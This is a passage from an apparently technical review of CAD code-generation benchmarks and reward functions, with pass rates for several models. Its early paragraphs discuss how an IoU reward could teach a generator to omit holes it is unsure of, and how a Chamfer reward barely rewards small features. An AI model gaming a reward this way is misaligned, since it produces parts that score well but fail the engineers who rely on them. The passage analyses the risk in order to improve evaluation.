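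The IoU reward raised every score, so these results show no sign that the model exploited it. The IoU reward produced higher validity, IoU and surface F-score than the DrawScore reward. *CADENA* (2026) also found that an IoU reward raised IoU and reduced the share of invalid programs.

IoU probably worked well here because the model started with an average IoU of only 0.338, when most of the error was in the overall shape. Once a generator gets the overall shape right, small features have little effect on IoU. In the plate example, adding all four holes correctly raises the IoU by only 0.019, while adding them in the wrong places lowers it by the same amount. A hole more than about 2.4 mm from its proper position results in a lower IoU than no hole. Training on IoU could therefore teach a generator to leave out holes when it is unsure of their positions, though no published experiment seems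 to have tested this.

The Chamfer reward in *CAD-Coder* (2025) has a similar weakness. It is 1 for distances below 0.00001 and decreases linearly to 0.01 at a distance of 0.5. BenchCAD reports an average distance of 0.00654 for the trained system. If both papers use the same scale, a part at that distance receives a reward of about 0.987, so fixing small features can increase the reward very little.

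The reward can also ignore size, as T3Bench's scores do. Following Ortho2CAD, Chen and colleagues scaled each part to match the reference before comparing the two, because the model often got the scale wrong during training and would otherwise have received no reward.

### Parts that must fit, move and survive changes

A part can have the right shape and still be a poor CAD model. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) had eight models each write a program for each of 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 598 of those (58.1%) violated at least one requirement for dimensions, features or manufacturing.

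Singh and colleagues also changed one dimension in each program and rebuilt the part. In one failure, changing the radius of a flange also changed the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes, which should have stayed the same. At the smallest radius, the simulated stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference part. Comparing parts only at the default size can't reveal such a fault. The best model on this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 41.4% of the time. Editing an existing part was easier, with success rates between 59.3% and 72.3%.

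These models are no longer the strongest, but newer ones show the same gap between code that runs and parts that meet the requirements. MUSE contains 106 designs, many of them with several parts that have to fit together. For a peg in a rectangular slot, it measures

clearance = width of the slot − width of the peg

A negative value means the peg is too wide. The benchmark also checks whether the right parts are present and properly connected. A vision-language model judges from drawings whether the design could serve its purpose. The table shows how often four models passed.

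| Model | Code runs | Valid geometry | All checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.06% | 89.62% | 57.55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.36% | 66.04% | 34.91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.42% | 58.49% | 23.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.09% | 56.60% | 22.64% |

Astra's code almost always ran, but more than two in five designs failed at least one check. Part of its lead might come from the setup. Dong and colleagues ran Astra through OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the other models through a plain interface, although every model had only one attempt.

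The average clearance error covers only the joints that the program could match and measure, so a weaker model can score better. Astra's clearances were off by 0.33 mm on average, enough to make a close-fitting joint jam or rattle. The much weaker MiniMax-M2.7 had an average error of only 0.20 mm, but Dong and colleagues suspect that it made simpler joints.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on industrial products in *RealCADBench* and found that different scores favoured different models. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of programs that ran (93.11%), but the parts those programs produced had an average surface IoU of only 0.139. Kimi K3 had the best IoU scores, though only 34.22% of its programs ran, and those may have been for the easier parts. Not all of the low surface scores reflect mistakes, because a photograph or short description leaves many dimensions unspecified. On 25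 assemblies, running GPT-5.5 inside Codex improved both IoU scores but lowered a vision-language judge's score by 6.98 points, so a developer could report the agent as better or worse by choosing the metric.

Models also have room to improve on other benchmarks. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 with CAD tools scored 45.7% on the 81 public tasks of CADGenBench, with 37.2% for generating parts and 58.8% for editing them. Claude Opus 5.5 appears to be the newest leader on another benchmark, according to the title of a release post cited in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026).

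Models still often get holes wrong. In MUSE, most models tended to produce fewer holes than the reference designs had. GPT-5.5 typically got the number right and the diameters nearly right, but made some holes too shallow. A hole too shallow for its screw can look correct from above.
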